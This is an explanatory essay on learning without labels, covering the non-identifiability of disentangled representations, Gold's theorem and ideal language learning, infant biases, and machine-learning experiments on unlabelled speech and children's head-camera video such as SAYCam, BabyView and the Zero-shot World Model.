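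### A dog on a lawn

Suppose a program gets unlabelled photographs of one dog, always in the same pose on the same lawn. The photographs differ only in how large the dog appears, which depends on the camera's distance, and how bright the light is. Size (z₁) and brightness (z₂) are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The program has to work out which two things vary.

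One program ends up with a number for size and a number for brightness. Another ends up with these two numbers instead:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

These are the same two axes rotated by 45 degrees. A large dog in bright light, with z = (1, 1), becomes u = (0, 1.41). A large dog in dim light, with z = (1, −1), becomes u = (1.41, 0). So u₁ measures something like "large and dim" and u₂ something like "large and bright". Few people would choose these as the two basic properties of a photograph.

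But the data can't rule this out. u₁ and u₂ each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal causes. The second program can draw them at random, turn the axes back, and produce photographs. Any given photograph then has the same probability under both programs, so their losses would be equal on any number of photographs. Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many such pairs of causes.

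A program that only has to generate or predict photographs does equally well with either pair. A readout can compute the dog's size as (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and two photographs labelled with the size would normally be enough to find that formula. The difference between the pairs matters to someone who wants to know what the causes are, or who wants to change the light without changing the dog by altering one number.

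### Bending the axes

This is an old problem in statistics. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes it along with a related problem. If two normally distributed variables are linearly related, you can't tell from the data which one affects the other.

In the simplest cases, the ambiguity comes from the bell curve. Suppose size and brightness were instead spread evenly between two limits. A plot of one against the other would fill a square, and turning the axes by 45 degrees to u₁ and u₂ would make it a diamond. At the corner where u₁ is greatest, u₂ can only be 0, so the two are no longer independent. Independent component analysis, which looks for independent causes, would therefore reject the turned axes. The same method can separate two voices that two microphones have picked up together.

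The method works for voices because microphones add them up. A camera image is not a sum of causes such as size and brightness, and the method fails once causes can combine in any way. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) shows that there are then always infinitely many solutions, and how to construct them. For example, suppose we have the heights and weights of many adults, and we replace each weight by the person's percentile among people of the same height. Tall and short people are equally likely to be at the 80th percentile, so the percentile is independent of height. A program could therefore explain the data by two independent causes, height and weight percentile among people of the same height. But weight and height percentile among people of the same weight would fit just as well.

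Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this for representation learning. A disentangled representation gives each cause a number of its own, as the first program did with size and brightness. The theorem assumes that there are at least two causes, that they are independent and vary continuously, and that the learner sees only separate observations. Under those assumptions there are infinitely many reversible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while

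∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j.

The condition means that a change in any one true cause changes every number in f(z). A model with f(z) as its causes produces the same observations with the same probabilities as the true model. A representation that is disentangled for one model is therefore completely entangled for the other, and the learner can't tell which model produced its data.

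The functions can be built from the rotation above by stretching each cause until it follows a bell curve, turning the axes, and undoing the stretching. Having evenly spread causes therefore doesn't solve the problem here, although it did for the microphones. Infinitely many examples would not help either. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with learning from labels, where even a simple method, such as copying the label of the most similar examples, gets closer to the best possible answer as examples accumulate.

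The theorem covers arbitrary models of how data arise, but real photographs come from one particular world, and real networks learn some solutions more easily than others. The theorem leaves open whether the solutions that ordinary networks learn most easily suit ordinary pictures.

### Twelve thousand networks

Locatello and colleagues tested this with six methods that were then the best available. In each, one network compresses a picture into ten numbers and another rebuilds the picture from them, while a penalty pushes the ten numbers towards being independent. The methods differ mainly in the form of the penalty. The researchers tried each method at six penalty strengths on seven collections of simple images, such as white shapes of varying size and position. They knew the true causes of these images, so they could score the results. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds,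 which fix the starting weights and other chance elements of training, for a total of 12,600 trained models.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often beat a run with a good one.

Researchers cannot easily recognise the lucky runs, because the scores require the true causes, which means labels. No label-free measure, such as how well a network rebuilt its pictures, reliably picked out the good runs. The researchers also tried choosing a setting by its score on one image collection and using it on another, with a different way of scoring. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen network in 54.9% of trials, barely better than chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled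 Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) added an eighth collection, which included real photographs of a robot arm, and reported 52.7%.

Some networks did separate the causes fairly well. That would have been almost impossible if nothing had favoured the true axes over the infinitely many others, so the networks and pictures together probably supplied some useful bias, though not enough to rely on. It is also unclear how much poor separation matters. The researchers compared how accurately a readout recovered the causes after 100 labelled examples and after 10,000, and networks with better separation scores did not reliably need fewer labels. They warn that this might change with methods that separate the causes more consistently.

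### What restores an answer

The theorem assumes separate observations in no particular order, but a baby sees the world as a continuous sequence. Suppose the pictures of the dog are frames of a video in which the light changes slowly while the dog keeps running towards the camera and away again. Let the correlation between one frame and the next be 0.9 for brightness and 0.1 for size. Within any single frame, u₁ and u₂ are still independent, but the correlation between u₁ in one frame and u₂ in the next is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4. Size and brightness have no such correlation across time, so a program that looks for two numbers that never help to predict each other will reject the rotation. If size and brightness changed at the same rate, the −0.4 would become 0 and the program could no longer rule out the rotation. Time order therefore helps only if the causes change differently over time.

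Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved in 2016 and 2017 that a signal's structure over time can also be used to identify causes that combine nonlinearly. In the 2016 method, a program cuts a recording into stretches and learns, without human labels, to tell which stretch each moment came from. To do this, it has to detect how the variability of each cause changes between stretches. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, Hyvärinen describes this as his first method that provably recovers the causes in the nonlinear case.

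Pairs of pictures also help. If two photographs show the dog at the same distance in different light, u₁ and u₂ both change between them, but their sum stays the same. A program given such pairs can find size by looking for what stays the same. Contrastive learning, described earlier, uses pairs like these, and *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) cites several theorems about this kind of training, including one showing that training on altered copies of an image separates what the copies share from what the alterations change.

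A few labels can also settle what is learned, as the two labelled photographs did in the example. The labels need not name the causes, since it can be enough to know something that affects how the causes vary, such as the kind of scene. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021) credits work from 2020 with connecting this result to the deep networks that Locatello and colleagues tested. Researchers are still looking for sufficient conditions, in papers such as *Mechanistic Independence* (2025).

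These remedies come from different sources. Video already contains time order. Pairs may occur naturally, as when a baby sees the same dog twice in one minute, or an engineer may create them. Labels have to come from someone who knows the answer.

### Learning a language without corrections

Linguists and psychologists have had a similar dispute since the 1960s. Children mostly hear sentences that belong to their language, and adults rarely point out which sentences don't. A child who believed that English also allows "Kicked Mary the boy" would never hear a sentence that disproved this, since every English sentence is also allowed in the larger language the child has in mind. Researchers still disagree about how many corrections children get and use, but suppose for now that they get none.

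E. Mark Gold made the problem precise in 1967. In his model, a language is a set of sentences. The learner hears an endless sequence that contains every sentence of the language at least once and nothing else. After each sentence the learner guesses the language, and it succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess after that. A learner masters a collection of languages if it succeeds with every language in the collection, whatever the order of the sentences.

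In one collection of dog languages, the first contains only "woof", the second contains "woof" and "woof woof", the third adds "woof woof woof", and so on. The collection also includes an unlimited language, which allows any number of woofs. For any learner, a hostile teacher can present sentences from one of these languages in a way that keeps the learner from ever settling on it. The teacher repeats "woof" until the learner guesses the first language, then mixes in "woof woof" until the learner guesses the second, and so on. If the learner always makes the expected guess, it hears every sentence of the unlimited language but keeps changing its guess forever. If at some stage it never makes the expected guess, the teacher keeps repeating that stage's sentences, and the learner never settles on the language it is hearing.

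Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that psychologists on both sides have often misread this result. Some take it to show that certain languages are too complex to learn, or to apply only to learners without biases or with unlimited memory. But any single language can be learned, since a learner that always guesses English, for example, is right about English whatever it hears. When a collection of languages is unlearnable, the reason is how they are related, as with the ever-larger dog languages and the unlimited one that contains them all. The theorem also covers every possible learner, so a bias can't make the whole collection learnable. It can only help the learner succeed with some of the languages by giving up on others.

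Dana Angluin later showed that a collection is learnable in this sense exactly when each of its languages has a finite set of telltale sentences that no smaller language in the collection fully contains. The unlimited dog language has no such set, because any finite set of its sentences also belongs to one of the limited languages. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) notes that most collections of formal languages fail this condition.

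Many cognitive scientists concluded that children must be born with knowledge that rules out most languages. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, replied with a learner that starts with no knowledge of grammar. It predicts using every computer program that reproduces everything it has heard, and it favors shorter programs by halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

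Such a learner can reject a grammar that allows too much, without any corrections. Suppose it hears only "woof" and "woof woof", equally often. It needs one bit to record each sentence using a grammar that allows only those two, and three bits using a grammar that allows eight equally likely sentences. Even if the looser grammar is 100 bits shorter to write down, the total length of grammar and recorded sentences is greater with it after 50 sentences. The same reasoning applies to "goed", an example from Chater and Vitányi. If English speakers used "goed" as often as "went", the chance of hearing "went" 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so the absence of "goed" is evidence that English doesn't allow it.

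They build on a theorem of Ray Solomonoff, who pioneered this kind of learning. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the language with the right probabilities. The learner's expected squared errors in predicting the next symbol then total at most about 0.35 × K over an infinite text. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. The learner therefore also comes to judge almost correctly which sentences are grammatical, and can produce sentences much as other speakers would.

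Both results are correct, because they start from different assumptions:

| | Gold | Chater and Vitányi |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner hears | Sentences in any order, even one chosen to mislead | The output of a computable process with some randomness, so that frequencies carry information |
| What counts as success | Naming exactly the right language, and never changing the guess | Predictions that come ever closer to the true probabilities |
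| How often it must succeed | On every possible sequence | With probability close to 1 |
| Languages it must cope with | Every language in a given collection | Any language that such a process could produce |
| Learner | Any function from sentences heard to guesses | One that weighs all programs by length, which no computer can do exactly |
| Amount of data | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Gold's result seems to depend largely on its assumption about what the learner hears. The hostile teacher chooses each sentence according to the learner's last guess, and in Gold's model a speaker may say "went" a billion times before using "goed". Parents don't talk like that. According to Chater and Vitányi, Gold himself allowed that demanding success on every sequence might be too strong. The weaker standard of success also seems reasonable for children, since no two native speakers agree about every sentence.

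Chater and Vitányi prove only that the input contains the information needed to learn a language. They note that a child may be unable to extract it and hears a limited amount of speech. Their learner is also biased towards short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. Changing the programming language alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which makes no difference with unlimited data. But a child who began with a programming language that made human grammars a million bits shorter would have a large head start.

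In an earlier commentary, *What can be learned from positive data*, Chater (2004) argued that if the lack of corrections made language impossible to learn, it would make all learning from experience impossible. Physicists, for example, never observe the events that the laws of nature forbid, yet they discover the laws.

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan relaxed the goal in another way, asking only that a learner produce new correct sentences, without having to say which language it has learned. They showed that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, even though, as *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) notes, the learner receives the same information as Gold's. The learner can succeed by staying within a part of the language it is sure of. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) describes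 a line of research on the resulting tension between producing only correct sentences and covering the whole language. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) points to large language models as a practical example, because they write new, grammatical sentences after training on correct text alone. These models train on far more language than any child hears.

The positive results for language don't contradict the theorem about hidden causes. Chater and Vitányi's learner is sure to predict well, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's is sure to produce correct sentences. But a learner can predict well even when the data don't determine its account of the causes, as with the two programs in the dog example, which predicted equally well but differed on what varied. An infant that has to reach for the dog or move out of its way may need more than good predictions.

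### Where an infant's biases come from

Newborns prefer top-heavy patterns, such as three dots arranged as two eyes above a mouth. Researchers once mistook this for a preference for faces, but Zaadnoordijk and colleagues report that it develops into one over the first months. Newborns also seem to prefer something about the way living things move. They prefer speech to other sounds, and the sing-song speech that adults use with babies to ordinary speech.

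Zaadnoordijk and colleagues distinguish a bias, which is part of the learning mechanism, from knowledge, which the mechanism works on. A baby can have such biases without knowing what a face or a word is. A preference for top-heavy patterns affects learning mainly by changing the data. A baby who keeps looking at faces gets more views of faces than of table legs, and so has more chance to find the regularities in faces.

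Very simple biases can also help machines learn. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues describe a computer-vision program built to detect when a moving patch of the image touches a still patch and makes it move or change. The program then learned from video to recognise hands and to tell where people were looking. Hands are among the most common causes of such events, so detecting the events helped the program find hands in the video.

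The main connections between regions of the infant brain also look much like an adult's, and networks that adults use for speech are present before babies can talk. By four months, faces and scenes activate the visual cortex in much the same places as in adults. But by then infants have had roughly a thousand hours of visual experience, so this pattern might be partly learned. Even newborns have heard speech in the womb, which may have shaped their preference for it. Early structure can also change. For example, the visual cortex can take on other tasks in people born blind, which does not happen in people who lose their sight later.

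Genes presumably supply most of the newborn's biases that don't come from experience in the womb. Natural selection could have produced these biases because some features of the world stayed the same for many generations: adults had faces, light changed slowly, and hands moved things.

### Is a bias a kind of supervision?

Hernandez-Garcia argues that purely unsupervised learning is an illusion, partly from the theorem of Locatello and colleagues and partly from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. Wolpert's theorem shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible worlds. For example, if you guess which of four unfamiliar dogs are friendly, there are 16 possible answers. If all 16 are equally likely whatever you have learned about other dogs, any way of guessing gets two dogs right on average. Doing better therefore requires prior knowledge,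 which Hernandez-Garcia says "is supervision".

The theorem shows that prior knowledge is needed, but calling that knowledge supervision is a choice of words. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which explains the theorem Hernandez-Garcia relies on, lists supervision and inductive biases as separate remedies.

Prior knowledge and data can substitute for each other. In Chater and Vitányi's framework, a child whose code shortens the description of human grammars by a million bits is as well off as one who has gathered a million bits of evidence for them. If evolution has given infants such a head start, it is unfair to compare the few examples they need with the many needed by a network that starts from random weights. Hernandez-Garcia suggests that training such a network may be more like evolution than like an adult learning a new concept, which seems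 a fair warning against citing infants as proof that little data is enough.

However, evolution can only supply what stayed the same over many generations. It can give a baby a bias towards speech, but the baby has to learn from experience after conception that an animal is called a "dog" in English and a "chien" in French, or whether "da" and "ta" are different sounds in its language. The dispute about infants is largely over how much of this must come from other people. Unlike an inherited bias, a person who names the dog can also respond to a mistake the child has just made.

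The essay *The illusion of unsupervised learning* goes further than Hernandez-Garcia and counts anything that steers a model as supervision, even the existence of data. That definition is too broad for researchers to ask what a father adds by correcting his child's words. With the narrower one, they can compare children who get more and less naming or correction, and train two otherwise identical networks, one with labels and one without.

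Hernandez-Garcia's argument rules out the position that a learner could find the right structure without any help, but few researchers hold that position. Those who cite infants as evidence for learning without labels usually mean that weak, general biases and a great deal of ordinary experience are enough. Whether they are enough depends on how well the biases match the world, so no theorem settles it. Engineers know what they have built into a machine, though, so they can train it on unlabelled sound or video and measure what it finds.

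## What machines learn from unlabelled speech and a child's own video

In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled still images from YouTube videos. One of its units came to respond to cats, and others to human faces and bodies.

To find the cat unit, the researchers had to show the network pictures that people had already labelled and check which unit's activity best matched the labels. Later experiments on speech and on children's video also needed a readout, a way of getting answers out of a representation, and their results depend a good deal on which readout they used.

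### Bag or beg

Much of the research on speech grew out of a competition, the Zero Resource Speech Challenge, which Emmanuel Dupoux and others launched in 2015. Entrants receive recordings with no transcript, dictionary or list of the language's sounds, and their systems have to find the sounds and words from the audio.

The organisers needed a way to grade a system that nobody has told which sounds exist. They chose the ABX test, which psychologists had long used on human listeners. A tester picks three recordings: A is a woman saying "bag", B is the same woman saying "beg", and X is a man saying "bag". The system turns each recording into its own representation, and a fixed formula measures the distance d between two representations. The system makes an error if X comes out closer to B than to A:

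ABX error = share of triplets in which d(B, X) < d(A, X)

Guessing gives 50%. Changing the speaker makes the test harder, because the difference between a woman's voice and a man's can mask the small difference between two vowels.

Kahn and colleagues (2020) ran the test on English audiobooks in *Libri-Light*. Standard acoustic measurements, which involve no learning, gave errors on about 21% of the triplets in which the speaker changed. They also trained a network to pick out the next moments of a recording from among decoys, a form of the contrastive learning described earlier. Its error was about 9% after 600 hours of audio and about 8% after 60,000 hours, so a hundred times more data helped very little. Gilkerson and colleagues estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. At 150 words a minute, that is roughly 200 to 800 hours of speech, so 600 hours is a realistic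 amount for a baby to hear in a year. Audiobooks are much cleaner than the speech a baby hears at home, though, because each has one person reading clearly into a microphone.

ABX needs hardly any readout, because the tester doesn't train a classifier on the system's representation. The tester uses labels to choose the triplets, but the system never sees those labels. A good score therefore shows that the representation separates the sounds of the language, but not that the system has sorted them into categories.

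In *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories* (2021), Schatz and colleagues trained one model on recordings of English and another on recordings of Japanese. In ABX tests, the English model was better at telling "r" from "l", a contrast that Japanese lacks, just as American babies become better at it than Japanese babies during their first year. But the units the models had formed were too brief and too variable to be the consonants and vowels of either language. Babies might also specialise in their native language without learning a list of its sounds, so the changes that psychologists observe in the first year don't prove that babies have learned such a list.

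### Brick or blick

Words have been harder to learn. In one part of the challenge, systems had to find stretches of sound that recur in the recordings, as words do. Some found a few good matches but left most of the speech unanalysed. Others divided all of the speech into pieces, most of which were not words.

The 2021 edition tested words through prediction instead. A model learns to predict the next bit of sound, and the test then checks whether it gives a higher probability to "brick" or to the invented word "blick". Google's AudioLM (2022), trained on about 60,000 hours of audiobooks, gave a higher probability to the real word in about 72% of such pairs, and to the grammatical phrase in about 65% of pairs like "the dogs sleep" and "the dogs sleeps". Both scores are well above the 50% that guessing would give, but 60,000 hours is roughly a century of a child's listening. Cuervo and Marxer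 (2024) estimated that the linguistic ability of speech models grows with scale up to a thousand times more slowly than that of models trained on text.

These tests, like ABX, do not require the model to have a list of words. Lavechin and colleagues (2025) use this in *Simulating early phonetic and word learning without linguistic categories*. Their network learned to predict continuous speech without being given words or having a separate step for dividing speech into them. It reproduced some of the order in which infants become sensitive to native sounds and familiar word forms. This fits Endress's view that a word can sound familiar to a learner that hasn't stored it.

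In 2025, Luthra and colleagues trained a speech model on many languages so that it could adjust quickly to a new one. After less than an hour of unlabelled recordings in the new language, it did better on tests of sounds and words than models trained on far more of that language. The long first stage of training corresponds to evolution, as in Hernandez-Garcia's comparison. Also in 2025, Charlot and colleagues trained a model on the kind of sound a baby actually hears, using 13,000 hours of audio in more than 40 languages from recorders that children wore. They tested whether it could tell if the speaker was the child wearing the recorder, another child, a woman or a man, which is a more basic task than recognising what was said.

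So far, models can learn from raw audio to separate the sounds of a language, using as much clean speech as a baby might hear. They learn word forms and grammar less well, even with far more speech. Researchers studying how children link words to things have mostly avoided the problem of learning from raw audio by transcribing the speech first.

### A camera on the forehead

Vision experiments can use video of what particular children saw. For SAYCam, which Sullivan and colleagues published in 2021, three families fastened small cameras to their children's heads from age 6 months to 32 months. Reported totals for SAYCam range from 400 to 500 hours of video. BabyView, a newer collection, has sharper video. Its 2025 release contains 868 hours that families recorded at home with 34 children, most of them younger than three, along with about 100 hours from a preschool.

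The child's video differs greatly from the photographs in ImageNet, where the labelled object tends to be large and central. It shows knees, carpet and the underside of tables, and it blurs whenever the child turns. It also leaves out much of the child's experience, such as touch and the intention to move.

In 2020, Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake cut SAYCam video into short episodes and trained a network to identify which episode a frame came from. This closely resembles Hyvärinen and Morioka's method for recordings, described earlier. The network's representation separated many everyday categories. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Orhan and Lake trained several kinds of network on 200 hours of video from one child. Across a range of tests, the best network reached on average about 70% of the performance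 of a strong network trained on ImageNet. Video from the two other children gave similar results.

Those scores come from readouts trained with labels. They measure how much information the representation holds about chairs, for example, but a child who had only the representation could not yet use it.

Some of the shortfall may be due to the camera, which records the whole scene sharply, whereas an eye sees detail only at the centre of its gaze. In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) used 3,600 hours of head-camera video from adults. A program predicted where each wearer was looking, and they cropped every frame around that point. They trained a network to give similar representations to moments a few seconds apart, and compared it with one that saw whole frames and learned from each separately. With one network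 design, their network recognised fine distinctions, such as breeds of pet and models of car, 38% of the time, compared with 34% for the whole-frame network. On broader categories the gain was about one percentage point. Networks that learn from curated photographs still performed much better.

### Sixty-one hours of Sam

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with a child's video, which was also the first to add words to it. The experiment used 61 hours of video from Sam, an Australian boy in the SAYCam dataset, recorded when he was between 6 and 25 months old. It tested whether a simple learner could connect words with things without any of the built-in rules that psychologists have proposed, such as a rule that different words have different meanings.

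A vision network first learned from Sam's video alone. The researchers then paired 37,500 transcribed utterances with 600,000 video frames, and trained the system to give matching utterances and frames similar representations and mismatched ones dissimilar representations. If "bucket" keeps occurring in utterances while a bucket is in view, the word's representation moves towards the visual representation of buckets. The system got no indication of which word mattered in utterances such as "There's the bucket" and "You want to pour that in the bucket?", or where in the picture to look.

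The researchers adapted a laboratory test of children's word learning. The network received a word and four frames from Sam's video, and had to choose the frame that matched the word. Random guessing would score 25%. Over 22 common words such as "ball", "car" and "stairs", the network scored 61.6%. When the researchers shuffled the training pairs, so that each utterance went with a random frame, the score fell to 26.7%. This is the most important control, because it shows that the network learned what the words meant from when they were spoken.

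CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7% on the same test. That partly reflects well on the smaller network, but it also suggests that the test limits how high any model can score, since many frames are cluttered and words like "floor" and "hand" apply to several of the four pictures.

Vong and colleagues also estimated how much labels would have helped by training a classifier with labelled frames on top of the same vision network, which had learned without labels. The classifier scored 81.6% with several thousand labels and 65.9% with one hundredth of them. The lower score was close to the score from natural speech, so they compared the number of examples behind each and concluded that one labelled frame was worth at least seven natural utterances containing the word. A child who hears speech all day can make up a factor of seven by hearing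 more examples.

The vision network had also learned much of what it needed before it was trained with words. The word "crib" occurs only three times in the transcripts, yet when another team retrained the system, it picked the crib 94% of the time. Views of a crib look much alike, so the network probably already grouped them closely, and training only had to link the word to that group. The network did poorly on words like "toy", which refer to things that look very different. It also confused "hand" with "sand", because people had mostly mentioned Sam's hands when he was playing at the beach.

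The network did worse on unfamiliar pictures. Vong and colleagues tested it on photographs of 64 kinds of object on white backgrounds, like the ones in infant experiments, and it chose correctly 34.7% of the time. It scored above 50% on only 16 of the 64 objects. CLIP scored 99.4% on these pictures, which are the kind it was trained on.

Evan Kidd, a psycholinguist who was not involved in the research, said the results should count as "existence proofs" (*How do babies learn words?*, Science News). They show that a learner could start learning words this way, but not that Sam did. Kidd suggested that a better test would be whether the network makes the same errors as children, such as calling every man "Daddy".

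### What the transcript supplied

Sam had to find the words in a stream of sound, whereas the network received a transcript. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the transcript gave the network explicit word boundaries, though it left out intonation and emphasis. Eight-month-olds had to divide speech into words when they heard *bidakupadoti*, and the speech models above still do this poorly. A transcript supplies the correct words, so it is supervision for recognising speech, but for learning what the words mean it is assistance, as is matching each utterance to the frames that follow it.

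Sam's family also helped. An adult who says "there's the bucket" while Sam is looking at one has labelled it. Sam himself helped by turning his head towards whatever interested him, which put it in the middle of the frame. Vong and colleagues note that the network benefited from his actions and attention, although it took no actions itself.

The result might also have been peculiar to one family or dependent on careful human transcription. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) transcribed all of SAYCam automatically with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, giving them 266,000 utterances and separate training sets for all three children. On Sam's original 22 words, the score fell slightly with the automatic transcripts, from 61.6% to 56.9%. Training on entirely different videos of Sam gave 57.1%, so the network had not just memorised the test scenes.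 Training on all the videos together, about three and a half times as much data, gave 63.2%.

Vong and Lake compared the three children using 41 words that all three families had spoken. The best networks scored 51% on Sam's data, 49% on the second child's and 43% on the third's. When Vong and Lake watched some of the third child's videos, they noticed that the parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. Three different network designs also scored about the same for any one child. This suggests that differences in how families talk matter more than the design of the network, but three children are too few to settle that, and the automatic transcripts did not separate adults' speech from the child's own.

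The automated transcription still depended on supervision. OpenAI had trained Whisper, which transcribed the new data, on about 680,000 hours of recordings paired with text, far more labelled speech than any child receives.

### Four hundred childhoods

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers raised a different objection in 2025, described in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The network went through Sam's recordings up to 400 times in shuffled order, whereas Sam lived each day once. Bowers argues that such differences undermine any conclusion about children.

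Going over the same 61 hours repeatedly adds no information about which words go with which objects, so the experiment can still show that the recordings contain that information. Chater and Vitányi similarly showed that ordinary sentences contain enough information to learn a grammar. But the experiment cannot show that a learner could extract the information by going through the recordings only once, as a child does, and Vong and colleagues were interested in how children learn.

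Jiang and colleagues measured the difference by training on Sam's data in the order he lived it:

| Training | Correct choices among four pictures |
|---|---|
| Shuffled, 400 passes | 57.3% |
| In order, one pass, no memory | 27.5% |
| In order, with earlier examples repeated | 36.4% |
| In order, repeated, with video divided into events | 43.4% |

The network learned almost nothing from a plain single pass. The best version of the system stored examples and mixed them with new ones as they came in. It also divided the video into events of about three minutes and learned that frames from the same event belong together. Together, these changes recovered about half of the lost performance.

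So Bowers was right that repetition accounted for much of the learning. The remedy also relied on repetition, though of a more lifelike kind, and on a memory large enough to hold 60% of the video Sam's camera had recorded. When the memory could hold only 12%, the system scored 38.5%, hardly better than a simpler system that repeated examples without dividing them into events. People remember and may replay past experience, especially in sleep, but nobody knows how much of a child's visual experience is available for replay in anything like this form.

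### Predicting a third of a second

The experiments so far needed either labels or words to get answers out of a representation. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both. Their system, the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), learns only to predict video. "Zero-shot" means that it does the task without being trained on it or shown solved examples.

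ZWM takes two video frames, 150 to 450 milliseconds apart, and divides each into 1,024 small square patches. It receives the whole first frame but only about 102 patches of the second, or 10%, chosen at random. It then fills in the missing patches, which is the masked prediction described earlier.

Hiding most of the second frame but none of the first forces the network to separate appearance from motion. Suppose a child watches a red ball roll across a rug. The network can copy the appearance of the ball and rug from the first frame. The 102 visible patches of the second frame are too few to redraw the scene, but they show where some of its parts have moved. To predict the rest, the network has to work out the motion and apply it to the whole ball. Very few patches are needed to convey motion. When Aw and colleagues revealed 1% of the second frame, or ten patches, the error on patches that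 stayed hidden fell by 65%, and at 10% it fell by about 90%.

Aw and colleagues work out how the ball moved by changing the input slightly and seeing how the prediction changes, because the motion can't be read directly from the network. They use the difference between Ψ(x′) and Ψ(x), where Ψ is the trained network, x is the original input and x′ is the altered one.

To measure the ball's motion, they paint a white dot on the ball in the first frame and have the network predict the second frame both with and without the dot. The two predictions differ mainly at the dot's new position. The shift from its old position to its new one is the ball's motion.

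For depth, they do the same with two pictures taken side by side, like the views from the left and right eyes. The point that shifts less between the two views is farther away.

To find the outline of an object, such as a ball on a rug, the researchers take a patch of the ball from one video frame and place it a little to one side in the next. They also hold the corners of the picture still to signal that the camera hasn't moved. The network then predicts a scene in which the whole ball has moved and the rug has not. The researchers count everything that moved with the patch as part of the ball. They do this for eight directions and combine the results.

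For simple physics, researchers show the network where a hand has moved and let it predict what happens to the objects the hand touches. The hand might push one block into another or pull away a support.

### What it learned from children

The table shows results for the larger version of ZWM, which has a billion parameters and was trained on the 868 hours of BabyView, equal to about three months of one child's waking life. The last two columns give results for a good representation with a plainer readout and for systems trained with labels.

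| Task | ZWM, children's video | ZWM, 7,000 hours of varied video | DINOv3, children's video, matching | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point between two frames | 65% | 74% | 35% | 63% (DPFlow) |
| Which of two points is farther | 89% | 96% | 73% | 100% (FoundationStereo) |
| Outlining objects (overlap, from 0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.62 (SAM2) |

DINOv3 is a self-supervised system from Meta that learns from single images. Aw and colleagues got answers from it by matching each patch with the most similar one in the other frame or, to find outlines, by grouping similar patches.

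ZWM's most striking result is on motion, where it did slightly better than a system trained on correct answers. Every system in that comparison could use only two frames. CoTracker3, which normally follows a point through an entire video, scored 58% under that restriction and 75% without it. The depth test has only 103 upright picture pairs, so a smaller version of ZWM that scored 94% got five more right. On outlines, DINOv3 did nearly as well as ZWM, and slightly better, at 0.52, when Aw and colleagues gave it images with four times as many pixels.

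On physics, ZWM was right 95% of the time, but by a lenient standard. A prediction counted as correct if it was nearer to the actual outcome than to the starting picture, and people had marked the hand's position in the second frame. By a finer measure, the predictions covered about 84% of the way from the starting picture to the outcome. V-JEPA2, another Meta system, predicts hidden parts of video in its own representation instead of in pixels. It scored 37% after training on BabyView and 96% after its usual training on a much larger collection. Aw and colleagues warn that the two systems' scores are on different scales, but the gap between V-JEPA2's own two scores is large enough to show that children's video suits some learning methods far better than others.

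Video from 34 children shows many more homes than video from one child, so Aw and colleagues trained another ZWM on 132 hours from a single child, recorded between 9 and 30 months of age. They compared it with a model trained on 132 hours drawn at random from all the children. The single-child model performed about as well as the full model on most tasks. They also trained on the single child's video in age order, in one pass, shuffling clips only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Performance stayed similar on every task.

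Jiang and colleagues got a very different result with words, where a single ordered pass nearly eliminated learning. A difference between the tasks may explain this. Almost any two frames contain some motion to learn from, so ZWM gets useful training examples several times a second, and the rules of motion stay the same as the child grows. Useful examples of the word "bucket" are rare. In an ordered stream, a contrastive learner's decoys also come from the same scene as the true pair, and often show the same bucket. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

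ZWM reached most of its eventual gain in judging depth after 5% of training, in physics after 9%, in motion after 17% and in outlining objects after 70%. Aw and colleagues advise caution in treating this order as a prediction about infants, because it partly reflects how hard each test is and how it is scored. They also compared ZWM's internal activity with recordings from the brains of people and macaque monkeys looking at pictures. Its early layers best matched early visual areas, and its later layers best matched later areas. Training on children's video rather than varied video made ZWM's match in the higher areas only about 2% worse, compared with 10% for V-JEPA2.

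### Representation or readout?

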